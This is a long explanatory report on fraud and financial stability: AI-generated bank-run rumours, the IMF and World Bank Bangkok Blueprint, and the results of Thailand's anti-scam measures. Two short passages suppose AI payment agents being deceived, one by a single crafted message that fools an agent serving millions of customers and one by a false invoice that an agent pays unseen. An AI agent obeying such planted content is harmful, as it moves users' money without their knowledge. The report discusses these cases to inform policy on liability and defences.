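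If actual fraud were ten times the recorded amount and the banks repaid every victim in full, the cost would be about a third of what they pay shareholders and about 5% of their capital. Shareholders would be unhappy, but the loss would be far too small to cause a crisis. In 2025 the Bank tested the same banks against a recession in which the economy shrank by 4.6% and unemployment reached 8.5%, and it judged that they could keep lending throughout.

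The comparison is a little too reassuring, because two of the seven, HSBC and Standard Chartered, earn most of their profits abroad. Fraud losses also fall unevenly. A young payment company with little capital and many mule accounts could fail from losses that a large bank would easily absorb, although its failure would probably not threaten other firms.

Fraud is much more dangerous to a bank when it deceives someone who controls the bank's own money. Heartland Tri-State Bank, a small lender in Kansas, failed in July 2023 after its chief executive, Shan Hanes, sent about $47 million of its funds to a fake cryptocurrency investment. This was the same kind of romance-baiting fraud that the scam compounds practise, but Hanes had access to a bank's funds, not just personal savings. Another bank took over the deposits, and the damage did not spread.

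The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which Bailey chairs, also raises the possibility of fraud in loans that banks finance but other lenders make. Banks may know little about the borrowers behind these loans, so a dishonest lender can cost a bank far more than any scam on a pensioner. This is a different crime from the one Georgieva and Bailey discussed in Bangkok.

### Rumours and bank runs

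Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can't repay everyone at once. If customers think others are about to withdraw their money, they have good reason to withdraw first. A rumour can therefore do far more damage than any scammer could do by stealing money.

Silicon Valley Bank in California lost $42 billion of deposits in 24 hours in March 2023, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). That was about a quarter of its deposits. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), the economists Cookson, Fox and colleagues measured how much Twitter users had discussed each American bank before the run. Banks that had been discussed more lost more of their share value during the run, even after the researchers allowed for bond losses and deposits above the insurance limit. Heavier discussion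 of a bank also predicted falls in its share price hour by hour.

The study suggests that social media made existing weaknesses worse. It doesn't show that posts can ruin a sound bank, since Silicon Valley Bank had lost heavily on its bonds. Share prices are also only an indirect sign of what depositors did.

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, economists employed and funded by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had better data on withdrawals. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), they used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month. Large depositors, mostly institutions, seem to have driven these runs. A criminal who frightened thousands of small savers with a fake video would not cause this kind of run, because small savers have less money to move and deposit insurance usually covers all of it.

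False messages have started a bank run before. In June 2014, anonymous texts and emails claimed that Bulgaria's First Investment Bank was in trouble, and customers withdrew about 800 million lev (roughly $550 million) within hours. The authorities called it an organised attack, and the bank survived with state support. The messages were easy to believe because the central bank had taken control of another large bank a week earlier.

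A rumour like this isn't necessarily fraud, since the customers in Bulgaria kept their money. It becomes fraud if its author deceives people for profit, for example after betting that the bank's shares will fall. A scammer could also tell customers that their bank is failing and offer them a "safe" account, which is the false police officer's trick on a larger scale.

In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a test of AI-made rumours about banks. They showed 500 UK residents false content about the safety of customers' money. Afterwards, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said somewhat likely, Tech Monitor reported. The researchers estimated that £10 of targeted advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits. Fenimore Harper may well gain business from banks that worry about rumours.

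With 500 respondents, the sampling error is only about four percentage points. The larger problem is that people can say they would move their money without having to do it. The respondents also had to look at the content, while most people scroll past adverts. The researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would prompt at least 405 people to act. If only one person in a hundred paid as much attention as the respondents, the same adverts would prompt about four people to act. Real customers could also check the news, ask a friend or read a denial from the bank.

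Adverts are so cheap that using them to start a bank run could be worthwhile for an attacker even if very few of the people who saw them withdrew their money. Reaching enough people would be harder, because four million customers would each have to withdraw £2,500 to remove £10 billion from a bank. In May 2026 the major UK banks held easily sold assets worth 142% of the withdrawals that regulators expect in a 30-day period of stress. These assets protect the banks well against a slow loss of deposits, but less well against one as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's.

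Some researchers now simulate bank runs with AI models in place of depositors. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), each simulated depositor receives information on the bank's condition, the previous round's withdrawals and its contacts' posts, then withdraws or stays. *Bank Run, Interrupted* exposes simulated customers to a viral panic post and varies the bank's reply, using a model whose answers the researcher first compared with those of real people. These simulations are useful for comparing possible replies but much less useful for predicting how many people would withdraw, because a language model has no savings to lose.

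In early 2025 the OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classed the danger of fake news causing bank runs as a hazard rather than an incident, because no such run had happened. The nearest case was in May 2023, when a fake AI image of an explosion near the Pentagon pushed down the price of contracts on American shares (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). Officials quickly denied the story and the effect faded. A bank has less time to correct a rumour if its customers can move their money by phone.

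Governments can stop some runs by lending to a troubled bank, but their arrangements for doing so are incomplete. Basar (2026) writes in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that, in the week of the Bangkok launch, the FSB reported gaps in the public funds meant to support failing banks while authorities reorganise them.

### Confidence in a payment system

People can also turn against a payment method without doubting their bank. In January 2025, false claims spread in Brazil that the government was about to tax transfers through Pix, the country's instant payment system. A deepfake of the finance minister announcing invented taxes circulated at the same time, and criminals sent people bills for the nonexistent Pix tax. The newspaper O Globo calculated that people made about 11% fewer Pix transfers between 4 and 10 January than on the same days in December.

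Part of that fall was seasonal, because Brazilians shop more before Christmas. The government withdrew the reporting rule that had prompted the rumour, and Pix kept growing. People feared the tax office more than thieves, but the episode shows how quickly false messages can change the way millions of people pay.

It did not endanger the banks, since customers who avoided Pix could use cards or cash. Individual users may give up a payment service after a fraud, but a threat to stability would require many shops and companies to refuse it at once, with no good substitute. That might happen in a country where one mobile-money company handles most payments, but there is no known case of fraud causing this.

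### Criminal money in small economies

The countries where scam operations are based face a different danger, because they receive the stolen money. In 2024 a study group of the congressionally funded United States Institute of Peace estimated that scams run from Cambodia earn more than $12.5 billion a year, about half the country's formal GDP. The figure depends on rough guesses about the number of scammers and how much each brings in, and much of the money probably does not stay in Cambodia. Even a fraction of it could push up property prices and make builders, landlords and officials dependent on crime.

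Banks that grow alongside the scam industry become vulnerable when the police act against it. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the founder of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running scam compounds, which the group denied. After Chen's arrest in January 2026, Cambodia's central bank put the group's bank into liquidation. The bank's failure was closely connected to the scam industry, but it resulted from the action against its owner rather than from losses from scammed customers.

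Smaller economies, such as East Timor and the Pacific island states to which some gangs have moved, are at greater risk. In a country with a GDP of $2 billion, an operation that took in $100 million a year would have revenue equal to 5% of GDP. The authorities might struggle to close it, and the economy could suffer if they did.

### Cyberattacks and a fall in AI investment

In the autumn of 2026, Bailey gave more attention to cyberattacks and a possible fall in AI investment than to fraud, and both could cause a crisis more directly. His August letter, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), covered both, and the FSB (2026) announcement of it does not mention fraud. Neither does the FSB's announcement of his October letter, published just before he spoke in Bangkok. However, Hunt and Koopman (2026) report in *Andrew Bailey* that he did warn about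 AI and financial crime in September.

Cyberattacks can hit many institutions at once. If hackers disable a software supplier that twenty banks share, all twenty may be unable to make payments, even if no customer has been deceived. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

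The Financial Policy Committee set out three scenarios in July. In the mildest, banks use AI to find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, although the constant repairs cause some failures. In the middle scenario, large banks protect themselves well, but attacks on shared suppliers, telecoms or power still disrupt several of them at once. In the worst, unrepaired weaknesses pile up, attacks spread through payments and trading, and confidence falls because nobody can tell how bad the damage is. In a survey of financial firms in the first half of 2026, 82% named cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the British financial system.

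Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. A flaw in the cryptography that protects payments could expose every bank that uses it, so this too is a problem of infrastructure more than of fraud.

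A fall in AI investment would spread through debt and share prices. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Bailey's August letter drew attention to investments that AI companies and large cloud providers make in one another, which could carry a shock across markets. The roughly $450 billion of AI-related debt that Dina reported is close to one estimate of worldwide scam losses in 2025, but the risks are very different. Scams take money from millions of separate people, while bad news about AI profits could hit the lenders behind that debt all at once, and some of them will have borrowed to invest.

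Officials connect the two dangers mainly because they could occur at the same time. In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Committee called the financing of AI increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and said that shared technology was also linking firms more closely. It found that the British system had been resilient so far. On 9 November, Bailey said that AI investment would threaten stability if returns disappointed or public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*. Widespread AI fraud might conceivably weaken that trust, but nobody has shown that scams affect how much investors put into AI.

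The Committee's work on payments points to a stronger link between AI, fraud and stability. In July it said that AI agents making payments raise new questions about authorisation, fraud detection and liability, and Bank staff are now studying them. At present criminals have to deceive victims more or less one by one, which limits how quickly losses can build up at any bank. If millions of customers let the same AI agent pay their bills, a criminal who found one message that fooled it could take money from many of them within hours. This is still conjecture, but such fraud would be faster and more concentrated than fraud is now.

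## What does the Bangkok Blueprint ask countries to do?

The Bangkok Blueprint lists 12 actions for countries to consider against cyber-enabled fraud, from writing a national strategy to freezing stolen money abroad. The IMF and World Bank meant it mainly for governments, financial regulators and financial firms, and it is not binding.

### From Bali to Bangkok

The 2018 Bali Fintech Agenda covered the benefits and risks of digital finance in general, while the Blueprint focuses on fraud. Thailand pushed for the Blueprint. On 27 January 2026, the country announced that it was ready to host the annual meetings, according to the Thai Ministry of Finance's *Thailand Announces the Launch of the Landmark* (2026). The Nation reported that Vitai Ratanakorn, the governor of the Bank of Thailand, complained on that occasion that international cooperation, research and practical guidelines on digital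 fraud were still limited. Thailand had therefore held talks with the IMF and the World Bank.

The plan at that stage was for member countries to pool ideas for a blueprint at the October meetings. By September the Bank of Thailand was already developing one, with the two institutions, to serve as a model for other countries, according to FinTech Global's *Thailand’s central bank moves to choke off digital fraud*. The paper was finished in time for the launch.

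Reports differ on Thailand's role in producing the Bangkok Blueprint. ThaiPublica called it a joint project with the Bank of Thailand, whereas the public broadcaster Thai PBS described it as an IMF and World Bank study, with information and comments from the central bank. PostToday wrote that the IMF and World Bank chose the name because Thailand had succeeded in reducing its losses, but the World Bank doesn't give that reason in its overview. The Bali agenda was also named after the host of that year's annual meetings, so the Blueprint's name is weak evidence that Thailand's policies work.

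A companion paper, *The Bangkok Blueprint in Action*, draws lessons from Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Thailand, IMF and World Bank Group Launch Fraud-Resilient Finance Blueprint* (2026). These four have better-funded regulators than most poor countries, which may struggle to copy them.

### Strategy and law

The 12 considerations fall under five pillars. Most of the details here come from Spring News' *รู้จัก Bangkok Blueprint แผนโลก 5 เสาหลัก สกัดแก๊งไซเบอร์ข้ามชาติ* (2026), a Thai guide to the framework. The first pillar covers strategy and law.

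Consideration 1 is a national strategy with a fresh assessment of the risks, a lead agency and measurable goals. Without a lead agency, the telecoms regulator can treat a scam as a banking problem while the central bank treats it as a police matter. A government could meet a target for fewer reported cases by making fraud harder to report, so a better target would be the share of stolen money that banks freeze within an hour.

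Consideration 2 is a legal framework that lets officials and firms act quickly. For example, a bank may suspect that stolen money has just reached a mule account but have no clear right to hold the money or warn the next bank. A new law could give it both rights. Regulators can also issue binding rules under existing laws, as the Bank of Thailand did in December 2025 with guidelines on digital fraud that focus on mule accounts. The guidelines apply to banks and payment companies, according to *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. They do not cover social media companies.

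### From prevention to recovery

The second pillar follows a fraud from before it starts until after the money has gone.

Under Consideration 3, banks and payment firms would build protection into their products from the start. For instance, a bank launching instant payments could set a low limit on a customer's first transfer to each recipient. Adding the limit later is harder because customers will be used to sending any amount instantly.

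In Consideration 4, the Bangkok Blueprint asks firms and authorities to look for weaknesses together and change their defences as criminals change their methods. For example, if a telephone company noticed thousands of messages offering a fake electricity refund and told the banks that morning, the banks could put a warning in their apps by the afternoon, before most recipients had replied.

Consideration 5 is a shared system for detecting suspicious accounts and payments in real time. Odd payments across a mule's accounts at several banks are easier to notice when someone can see all of them. Thailand already has a shared database of mule accounts, the Central Fraud Registry. But a mistaken entry in such a database could shut an honest person out of every bank at once. CGAP argues that governments have to make conscious choices between protection, privacy, financial integrity and inclusion,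 and those aims clearly conflict here.

Consideration 6 is a common procedure for stopping payments and helping victims after a fraud. According to the FATF toolkit on fraud, only 4% of scam victims worldwide recover their losses. Slow responses are part of the problem, but countries also need a rule for dividing any money they save. Suppose three victims each sent 100,000 baht to the same mule account and the bank froze the 60,000 that was left. It could give each of them 20,000, or give everything to the last person who paid, on the grounds that the earlier victims' money had already gone. Spring News reports that the framework calls for fair treatment of victims, but people could reasonably defend either rule as fair.

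### Existing powers

The third pillar covers tools that most countries already have. Under consideration 7, regulators would set cybersecurity standards for financial firms and for the infrastructure they share. Cybersecurity matters for scams because a criminal who steals a bank's customer list can phone people and quote their real account details.

Consideration 8 is to apply anti-money-laundering rules to fraud. In February, the FATF published a paper on using its existing standards for this purpose. Its toolkit recommends suspending suspicious transactions early, making clear who is sending and receiving money, and finding out who really owns a company. For example, a gang may collect money in the account of a trading company whose registered director is a cleaner paid to sign the forms. If the bank asks only for the director's passport, it won't find out who controls the company.

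Thailand has also tightened its rules on cash and gold, which criminals can use to make stolen money harder to trace. FinTech Global reported that banks would have to run extra checks on cash deposits above 5 million baht (about $150,000) and that cash purchases of gold worth 10 million baht or more would face tighter restrictions. An ordinary scam victim loses far less than these amounts, so the rules are more likely to affect people who collect the proceeds of many scams.

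Consideration 9 of the Bangkok Blueprint is to prosecute the transnational gangs that do the most harm, seize their assets and publicise arrests to deter others. The emphasis on high-impact cases is sensible because police judged by how many people they arrest could meet their quota with trafficked workers from a single compound and leave the owners free.

### Cooperation and consumers

The fourth pillar has two considerations. Consideration 10 is cooperation within a country between banks, telephone companies, digital platforms and police. A platform can see who paid for an advertisement, while a bank can see which of its customers lost money after clicking on it. If they share this information, the platform can remove the advertiser's other advertisements and the bank can warn people who are about to pay the account that received the money.

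Consideration 11 is to exchange information and freeze money across borders before criminals can launder it. For instance, a bank in Singapore could agree in advance to hold a suspicious transfer for 24 hours if a bank in Bangkok asked, which would give the authorities time to prepare a formal request. The PIE task force has its own considerations for fast cross-border payments, also addressed to public bodies and private firms. It made them ambitious on purpose, arguing that more modest goals would lack clarity, pace and direction.

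The fifth pillar and consideration 12 cover protecting consumers and making them more resilient. Chang and colleagues' collection of more than 50 anti-fraud examples includes education, which can take the form of telephone games, as it did for Airtel customers in Uganda. According to Thairath, a Thai newspaper, the framework also supports fair access to credit for elderly people and small businesses. This support for credit access is closer to Georgieva's worry about street-food sellers than anything in the other pillars.

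### AI in the framework and in the speeches

Georgieva said at the launch that AI was making fraud larger and more severe, but the World Bank's overview of the Blueprint doesn't mention AI, and none of the five pillars is about it. The overview attributes the growth of fraud to digitalisation and to large-scale operations, often linked to organised crime. AI is probably not central to the framework, although the full Blueprint may discuss it.

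The difference in emphasis is partly justified, because many of these defences work the same way whatever tools criminals use. A bank can freeze a mule account without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote to the victim. The framework also fits the evidence on losses, which points to a smaller role for AI so far than the speeches suggested.

Identity checks are an exception. PostToday lists face scans among Thailand's successful measures, but face-swapping software is designed to defeat such scans. A country that added a face scan under consideration 3 could find within a few years that it was no longer strong proof of identity. The word "adaptive" in the title of consideration 4 would cover an upgrade, but it doesn't help a regulator decide when to make one.

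AI agents can make it harder to tell whether a fraud is authorised or unauthorised. Suppose a woman lets an agent pay her bills, and a criminal sends it a false invoice, which the agent pays. She gave general permission for such payments, but she never saw this one and nobody deceived her. In many countries, her chance of getting the money back could depend on how the fraud is classified.

The institutions have also promoted AI as a defence against fraud. The payments trade press article *IMF Says AI Can Win Fraud Fight if Banks Start Sharing Data*, from PYMNTS, links AI's success to shared data, the subject of consideration 5. Many of the measures that Chang and colleagues collected also use AI.

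Sharing data could help banks stop fraud while delaying fewer honest payments, as an invented example shows. Suppose customers make 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and an AI system catches 90% of the frauds but wrongly stops one in 1,000 honest payments. It stops 900 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments, or about 11 honest payments for every fraud. If information from other banks cut the false alarms to one in 5,000, the system would stop only about 2,000 honest payments, or roughly two for every fraud. Banks could then hold suspicious payments for longer, because far fewer honest customers would be waiting.

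### A framework without obligations

The World Bank calls the Blueprint "a nonprescriptive framework, not formal IMF and World Bank Group policy guidance", so countries don't have to follow it. The World Bank encourages governments to adapt the Blueprint's considerations to local conditions. It doesn't rank the considerations, but it suggests starting with an assessment of risks and gaps, a national strategy and the necessary laws.

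This flexibility makes sense because a country where most people pay through one mobile-money company needs different defences from one with dozens of banks, and because governments would probably have taken years to negotiate binding rules. But flexibility also makes it hard to tell whether a country is following the framework. In response to consideration 6, a government could say it had a recovery mechanism whether it had set up a centre that freezes stolen money within ten minutes or just a web page and a telephone number that nobody answers at night.

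The Blueprint has no dedicated funding, as far as the World Bank's overview shows. CGAP notes that authorities must decide where to invest limited resources, and that choice will probably be hardest in poorer countries. A central bank with a few fraud specialists can write a strategy fairly cheaply, but a real-time detection system needs engineers, equipment and staff to answer the alerts.

The other weak point is that the framework concentrates on the financial sector, where central banks and financial regulators have direct authority. The World Bank itself describes financial-sector measures as "necessary but not sufficient", because so much fraud begins elsewhere, and it wants coordination and accountability to extend to platforms and telecoms companies. Central banks can order banks to check for mule accounts, but in most countries they can only ask social media companies to check their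 advertisers.

The speakers at the launch wanted more than coordination. Bailey wanted platforms to get involved, and ThaiPublica reported that Thai finance minister Ekniti Nitithanprapas said platforms and telecoms companies must share the responsibility. A government could use consideration 2 to write such a duty into law, but the Blueprint doesn't require it to.

### What could give it force

Standard-setting bodies could turn parts of the Blueprint into firmer rules. Thai PBS reported that Thailand hopes the FATF and the FSB will continue the work, for example by setting a common standard for sharing data between countries. The FATF probably has more leverage because it publishes assessments of countries' laws, and a bad assessment can make foreign banks wary of doing business in that country. The FSB relies more on its members to voluntarily adopt what they have agreed.

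The World Bank expects the Blueprint to inform its own and the IMF's discussions with national authorities and their contributions to standard-setting bodies. A finance minister who needs money or technical help from either institution has some reason to take the Blueprint's considerations seriously, even if they are optional.

Britain will have another opportunity when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It could ask the FSB and the FATF to agree on how quickly banks should respond to a foreign request to freeze money, and to publish each country's record. But Bailey's promise in Bangkok was about faster cross-border payments, and he didn't commit Britain to putting the Blueprint on the agenda. The payments programme has had G20 support from the beginning and has still run into obstacles, which suggests that such support has limits.

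After the launch, a board member of Thailand's securities regulator called the Blueprint a starting point for cooperation against crime that uses AI and digital assets, PostToday reported on 22 October. He said Thai law and supervision had to catch up with cross-border transactions, which suggests even the host country has work to do under consideration 2.

In November, the Bank of Thailand set out three priorities that closely resemble the Blueprint's themes: preventing fraud early instead of trying to recover the money afterwards, sharing responsibility across the whole system, and working with other countries, according to Bangkokbiznews. The central bank was already moving in this direction before the launch, so Thai policy may have shaped the Blueprint more than the other way round. The Blueprint's influence abroad will take longer to judge. Thairath described it as a framework for countries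 to adapt over the next one to three years, and few governments could pass a new fraud law within two months.

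## Which measures against fraud have worked?

Several countries adopted measures like those in the Bangkok Blueprint years before its launch, so some results are already available. Speakers in Bangkok cited Thailand as a success. Its reported fraud losses fell from more than 43 billion baht (about $1.3 billion) in 2024 to 32 billion in 2025, and were a little over 9 billion in the first half of 2026. The fall is probably real, but it is much harder to say which measure caused it. One of the measures also froze the accounts of honest traders.

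### How Thailand's measures work

Thai fraud victims can call the Anti Online Scam Operation Centre on 1441 at any hour. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society opened the centre in November 2023 to bring together the police, the Anti-Money Laundering Office, the central bank and the telecoms regulator. According to Pattaya Mail's *Online crime center reports 44% drop in losses, plans further measures*, the centre has banks halt electronic transactions on the suspect account for seven days. The victim also files a police complaint.

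The Star's *New Thai agency successfully recoups over 50% of funds lost* (2024) reported that in January 2024 the centre froze enough accounts to recoup 1.9 billion of 3.4 billion baht. "Recoup" overstates the result, because frozen money still has to be returned to the right victim. Most victims also call too late. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) quoted Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, as saying that victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it.

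The Central Fraud Registry, the banks' shared register of suspect accounts, targets the accounts that receive money from fraud. The Bank of Thailand and the Thai Bankers' Association announced in September 2024 that all commercial banks had been using it since August to exchange the names of suspected mules. The banks also began to act against the person instead of the single account. If a student rents out his account at one bank and has accounts at three others, all four banks can now block his online transactions until he comes in and explains himself, and they may refuse to open a new account for him.

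The register grades suspects by the strength of the evidence. In the two most serious grades, a victim has gone to the police and officers have confirmed illegal activity. In the least serious, no customer has complained, but a bank has seen enough unusual activity to warn other banks and the police. According to Thai PBS World's *Thai consumers increasingly vulnerable to scams in AI era*, the grade determines whether a person must appeal to the bank, the cybercrime police or the Anti-Money Laundering Office.

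Banks also have to check customers more closely. The central bank's December 2025 guidelines require them to ask what a new account is for and to rate each customer's risk of becoming a mule or a victim, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. Thai banks also use face scans. These can stop a criminal who has bought someone's password, but not an account holder who cooperates with the gang or a victim who makes the payment herself.

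Transfer limits slow the money down even if nobody has noticed the fraud. In August 2025, the Bank of Thailand introduced a daily limit of 50,000 baht (about $1,500) for new and high-risk customers, Regulation Asia reported. If 200,000 baht arrives in a newly opened mule account, criminals can empty it in minutes unless there is a limit. Under the Thai limit, they can move 50,000 that day and another 50,000 after midnight, so half the money is still there when the average victim reports the fraud 20 hours later. Criminals can get around the limit by renting older accounts or using more of them, but that costs money.

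### Fewer losses, but not fewer cases

Official figures for shorter periods show a pattern that is obscured in the annual totals. These shorter-period figures come from different announcements and may not cover exactly the same things.

| Period | Cases a day | Losses a day (million baht) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 118 |
| January 2025 | 1,005 | – |
| 2025 | – | 88 |
| 23–29 November 2025 | 933 | 61 |
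| January–April 2026 | 1,016 | 62 |
| 19–25 July 2026 | – | 25 |

The number of cases was about the same in early 2026 as in January 2025, so the decline in losses up to then came mostly from smaller losses per case. Measures that limit large transfers or freeze them midway would have this effect, but so could a change in the kind of fraud. Of the 121,921 cases reported from January to April 2026, about 70% involved goods and services and cost an average of 15,727 baht, according to Thairath. The remaining 30% cost more than ten times as much on average.

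Losses then seem to have dropped suddenly. Of the half-year total, 7.48 billion baht was lost in the first four months of 2026, which leaves only about 2 billion for May and June, or roughly half the earlier daily rate. *Cyber Police Scam Alert!! Scammers Stole 177 Million Baht* (Tomas, 2026) gives the losses for one week in July, which fit this lower rate. None of the measures described above began that spring, so the cause may lie outside Thailand, or the half-year total may leave out some cases.

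In late November 2025, officials credited their suppression measures and public warnings with a 31% fall in losses from one week to the next, according to The Nation's *ACSC reports 392 fewer online scam cases*. One week's fall is weak evidence, because a few large frauds can change the figure. The measures are unlikely to have worked that fast, and the previous week may have been unusually bad.

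Raids abroad are the main alternative explanation for the fall in losses. The same officials said that operations such as the one at Shwe Kokko, a scam hub in Myanmar, had pushed gangs to relocate. A gang makes fewer calls while it moves, and it may target other countries from its new base. This could also explain why losses fell while the number of cases stayed level, if the foreign call centres ran the scams that took the most money and local fraudsters ran the fake shops.

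Thailand cut power to the border compounds in February 2025, and call-centre fraud fell by 67%, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Scam Cases Drop 20% But 10,000+ Scammers Still Active* (2025). By September, the authorities were again receiving more than 1,000 cases a day. Cutting the power probably helped, but the drop in cases didn't last.

Surveys provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. GASA's estimate of Thai losses fell 43%, from 115.3 billion baht in its 2025 survey to 65.86 billion in 2026. EconoTimes' *GASA Survey Estimates Thailand Scam Losses at About $1.85 Billion* (2026) reported that the share of adults who had come across a scam rose from 72% to 79% over the same period. If both changes are real, criminals kept trying but succeeded less often, which supports the view that Thai defences improved.

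However, the survey is a weak guide to how much money people lost. GASA's *Thailand Faces Unprecedented Scam Crisis with ₿115.3 Billion Lost Annually* reports that about 14% of 1,000 people had lost money in the earlier survey. In the later one, about 10% of 1,290 had. Each estimate of the amount lost is therefore based on only about 130 or 140 people, and one or two large losses could account for much of the change.

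Estimates of how much Thailand was losing to scams at the outset are uncertain. Cogan, in *Thailand's Anti-scam Efforts are well Behind the Pace of Criminality*, puts losses in 2024 at 60 billion baht. In the Bank of Thailand's own series, money that victims transferred themselves fell from 8.59 billion baht in the second quarter of 2024 to 1.81 billion two years later. That is a drop of 79%, but the bank measures it from the worst quarter on record, so the drop would be smaller from any other quarter.

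### Where the 42% comes from

Kant credited the 1441 centre with reducing victims' losses by more than 42%, but Bangkokbiznews gave no dates for the comparison. She may have been comparing the first half of 2026 with an average half-year in 2025, because reported losses fell by roughly 42% between those periods. They fell by only 26% between 2024 and 2025.

The number is probably older, though. *Thailand's Anti-Online Scam Operation Centre Wins "WSIS Prizes 2025" in Geneva* (2025), which announced a prize linked to a UN summit on the information society, already said that the centre had reduced the damage from online crime by 42%. In late 2024, after the centre's first year, the government said it had reduced cases and damage by about 44%, according to Bangkok Post's *Govt hails use of 1441 hotline*.

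That earlier claim seems inconsistent with the annual figures. Losses were 3.4 billion baht in January 2024 and averaged about 3.6 billion a month over the whole year, so 2024 as a whole was no better than its first month. The government may have compared a bad month with a good one. All these percentages measure how losses changed while the centre was open, but they don't separate the effect of its work from that of the register, the transfer limits or the raids.

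From October 2025 to June 2026, the Thai government closed more than 351,000 mule accounts, froze 3.6 billion baht in assets and arrested more than 29,000 suspects, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). The government said this had helped 862 victims and prevented losses of 82 million baht, less than Thais were losing to scams every two days in early 2026. The direct benefit to victims was small, though closing accounts may prevent many other frauds that nobody can count.

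### Honest traders with frozen accounts

In September 2025, Thai authorities traced stolen money and froze every account it had passed through. That can include the account of a noodle seller who sold lunch to a money mule and had no way of knowing where the payment came from.

Complaints spread on social media over a mid-month weekend. People queued at cash machines, and shops put up signs refusing transfers, including a satay stall in Nakhon Ratchasima and a chicken-rice shop in Chanthaburi. Some customers had also seen negative balances, which the central bank blamed partly on a faulty data update at one bank, according to The Nation's *BoT Explains 'Negative' Bank Balances and Unfreezing Delays* (2025).

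Khaosod English wrote that the freezes had caught thousands of innocent people, but officials disagreed. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that officials suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. After reviewing more than 100 complaints, they unblocked only 11 accounts, because most of the others they reviewed had a direct link to the fraudulent money. In another group, about 300 people supplied the necessary information, and only 10% got their accounts back.

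These figures don't show that nine in ten of the complainants were guilty. The noodle seller also has a direct link to the fraudulent money, since she received some of it. In Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025), Daranee gave a different reason for the low number, saying that only 11 accounts were unfrozen immediately "due to verification limitations". Nobody has published a count of the suspended accounts that belonged to innocent people, but if 10% did, that would be about 1,000 a week, and the total would reach Khaosod English's "thousands" within a month.

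The authorities corrected the policy quickly. They promised to suspend only the suspicious amount instead of the whole account, to notify customers by text message or in their banking app, and to review complaints three times a day. Banks would release innocent customers' money within four hours or at most one working day, down from three to seven days. Priority went to small balances and to merchants who regularly receive payments for food or goods.

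The Bank of Thailand later confirmed that people had withdrawn unusual amounts of cash in September 2025 and that many merchants had turned to cash payments. Behaviour returned to normal by October, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). Georgieva warned of this kind of retreat to cash, but here people feared a measure against fraud rather than the fraudsters. The episode also shows how quickly confidence can return when the authorities admit a mistake and fix it. But Thai PBS World was still reporting in 2026 that innocent people had found their accounts suspended.

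### Results in other countries

Australia has had one of the clearest declines in scam losses. Its National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023, counted losses of A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. The centre shares reports between banks, police and telephone companies. The financial regulator also began taking down fake investment sites in July 2023. According to the PIE task force, banks also report frauds to one another through a non-profit network, the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange.

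Australian telephone companies began blocking scam calls at the end of 2020, but losses still rose steeply until 2022, so call blocking was not enough on its own. Most Australian banks introduced payee-name checks only in 2025, too late to explain the fall in losses that followed. Sharing reports and removing websites are therefore the more likely causes, although investors may also have become more careful after two very bad years.

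Britain's experience with name checks is less encouraging. The largest banks introduced them in 2020, but losses to authorised fraud rose to £583 million in 2021 before falling to £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024, according to UK Finance. A name check can catch a fraudster who claims to be the victim's builder while using a stranger's account, but it can't restrict mule accounts, as the PIE task force points out.

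Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Brazil is one of the few other countries with a similar law. British losses to authorised fraud still rose by 12% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, though the delay may have stopped some frauds, particularly those in which the caller insists that the victim act at once.

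Police in Singapore recorded fraud losses of S$456 million in the first half of 2025, about 13% less than a year earlier. In July 2025, after that decline, a law took effect that lets police restrict a victim's bank account if she refuses to believe she is being deceived. It addresses one of the hardest kinds of authorised fraud, in which the customer still wants to pay after the bank has warned her.

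Malaysia's National Fraud Portal, which automates the tracing of stolen money between banks, reduced tracing time by 75% and increased the amount of money frozen by 28%, according to the PIE task force. These changes are easier to attribute to the portal than a fall in national losses would be, because the portal does the tracing. But the figures don't measure how much of the frozen money victims got back.

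Overall, measures that act on accounts and websites appear to have worked better than those that rely on victims to notice something wrong. The comparison is rough because each country introduced several measures at once and the same gangs can move between countries.

### How banks use AI to find fraud

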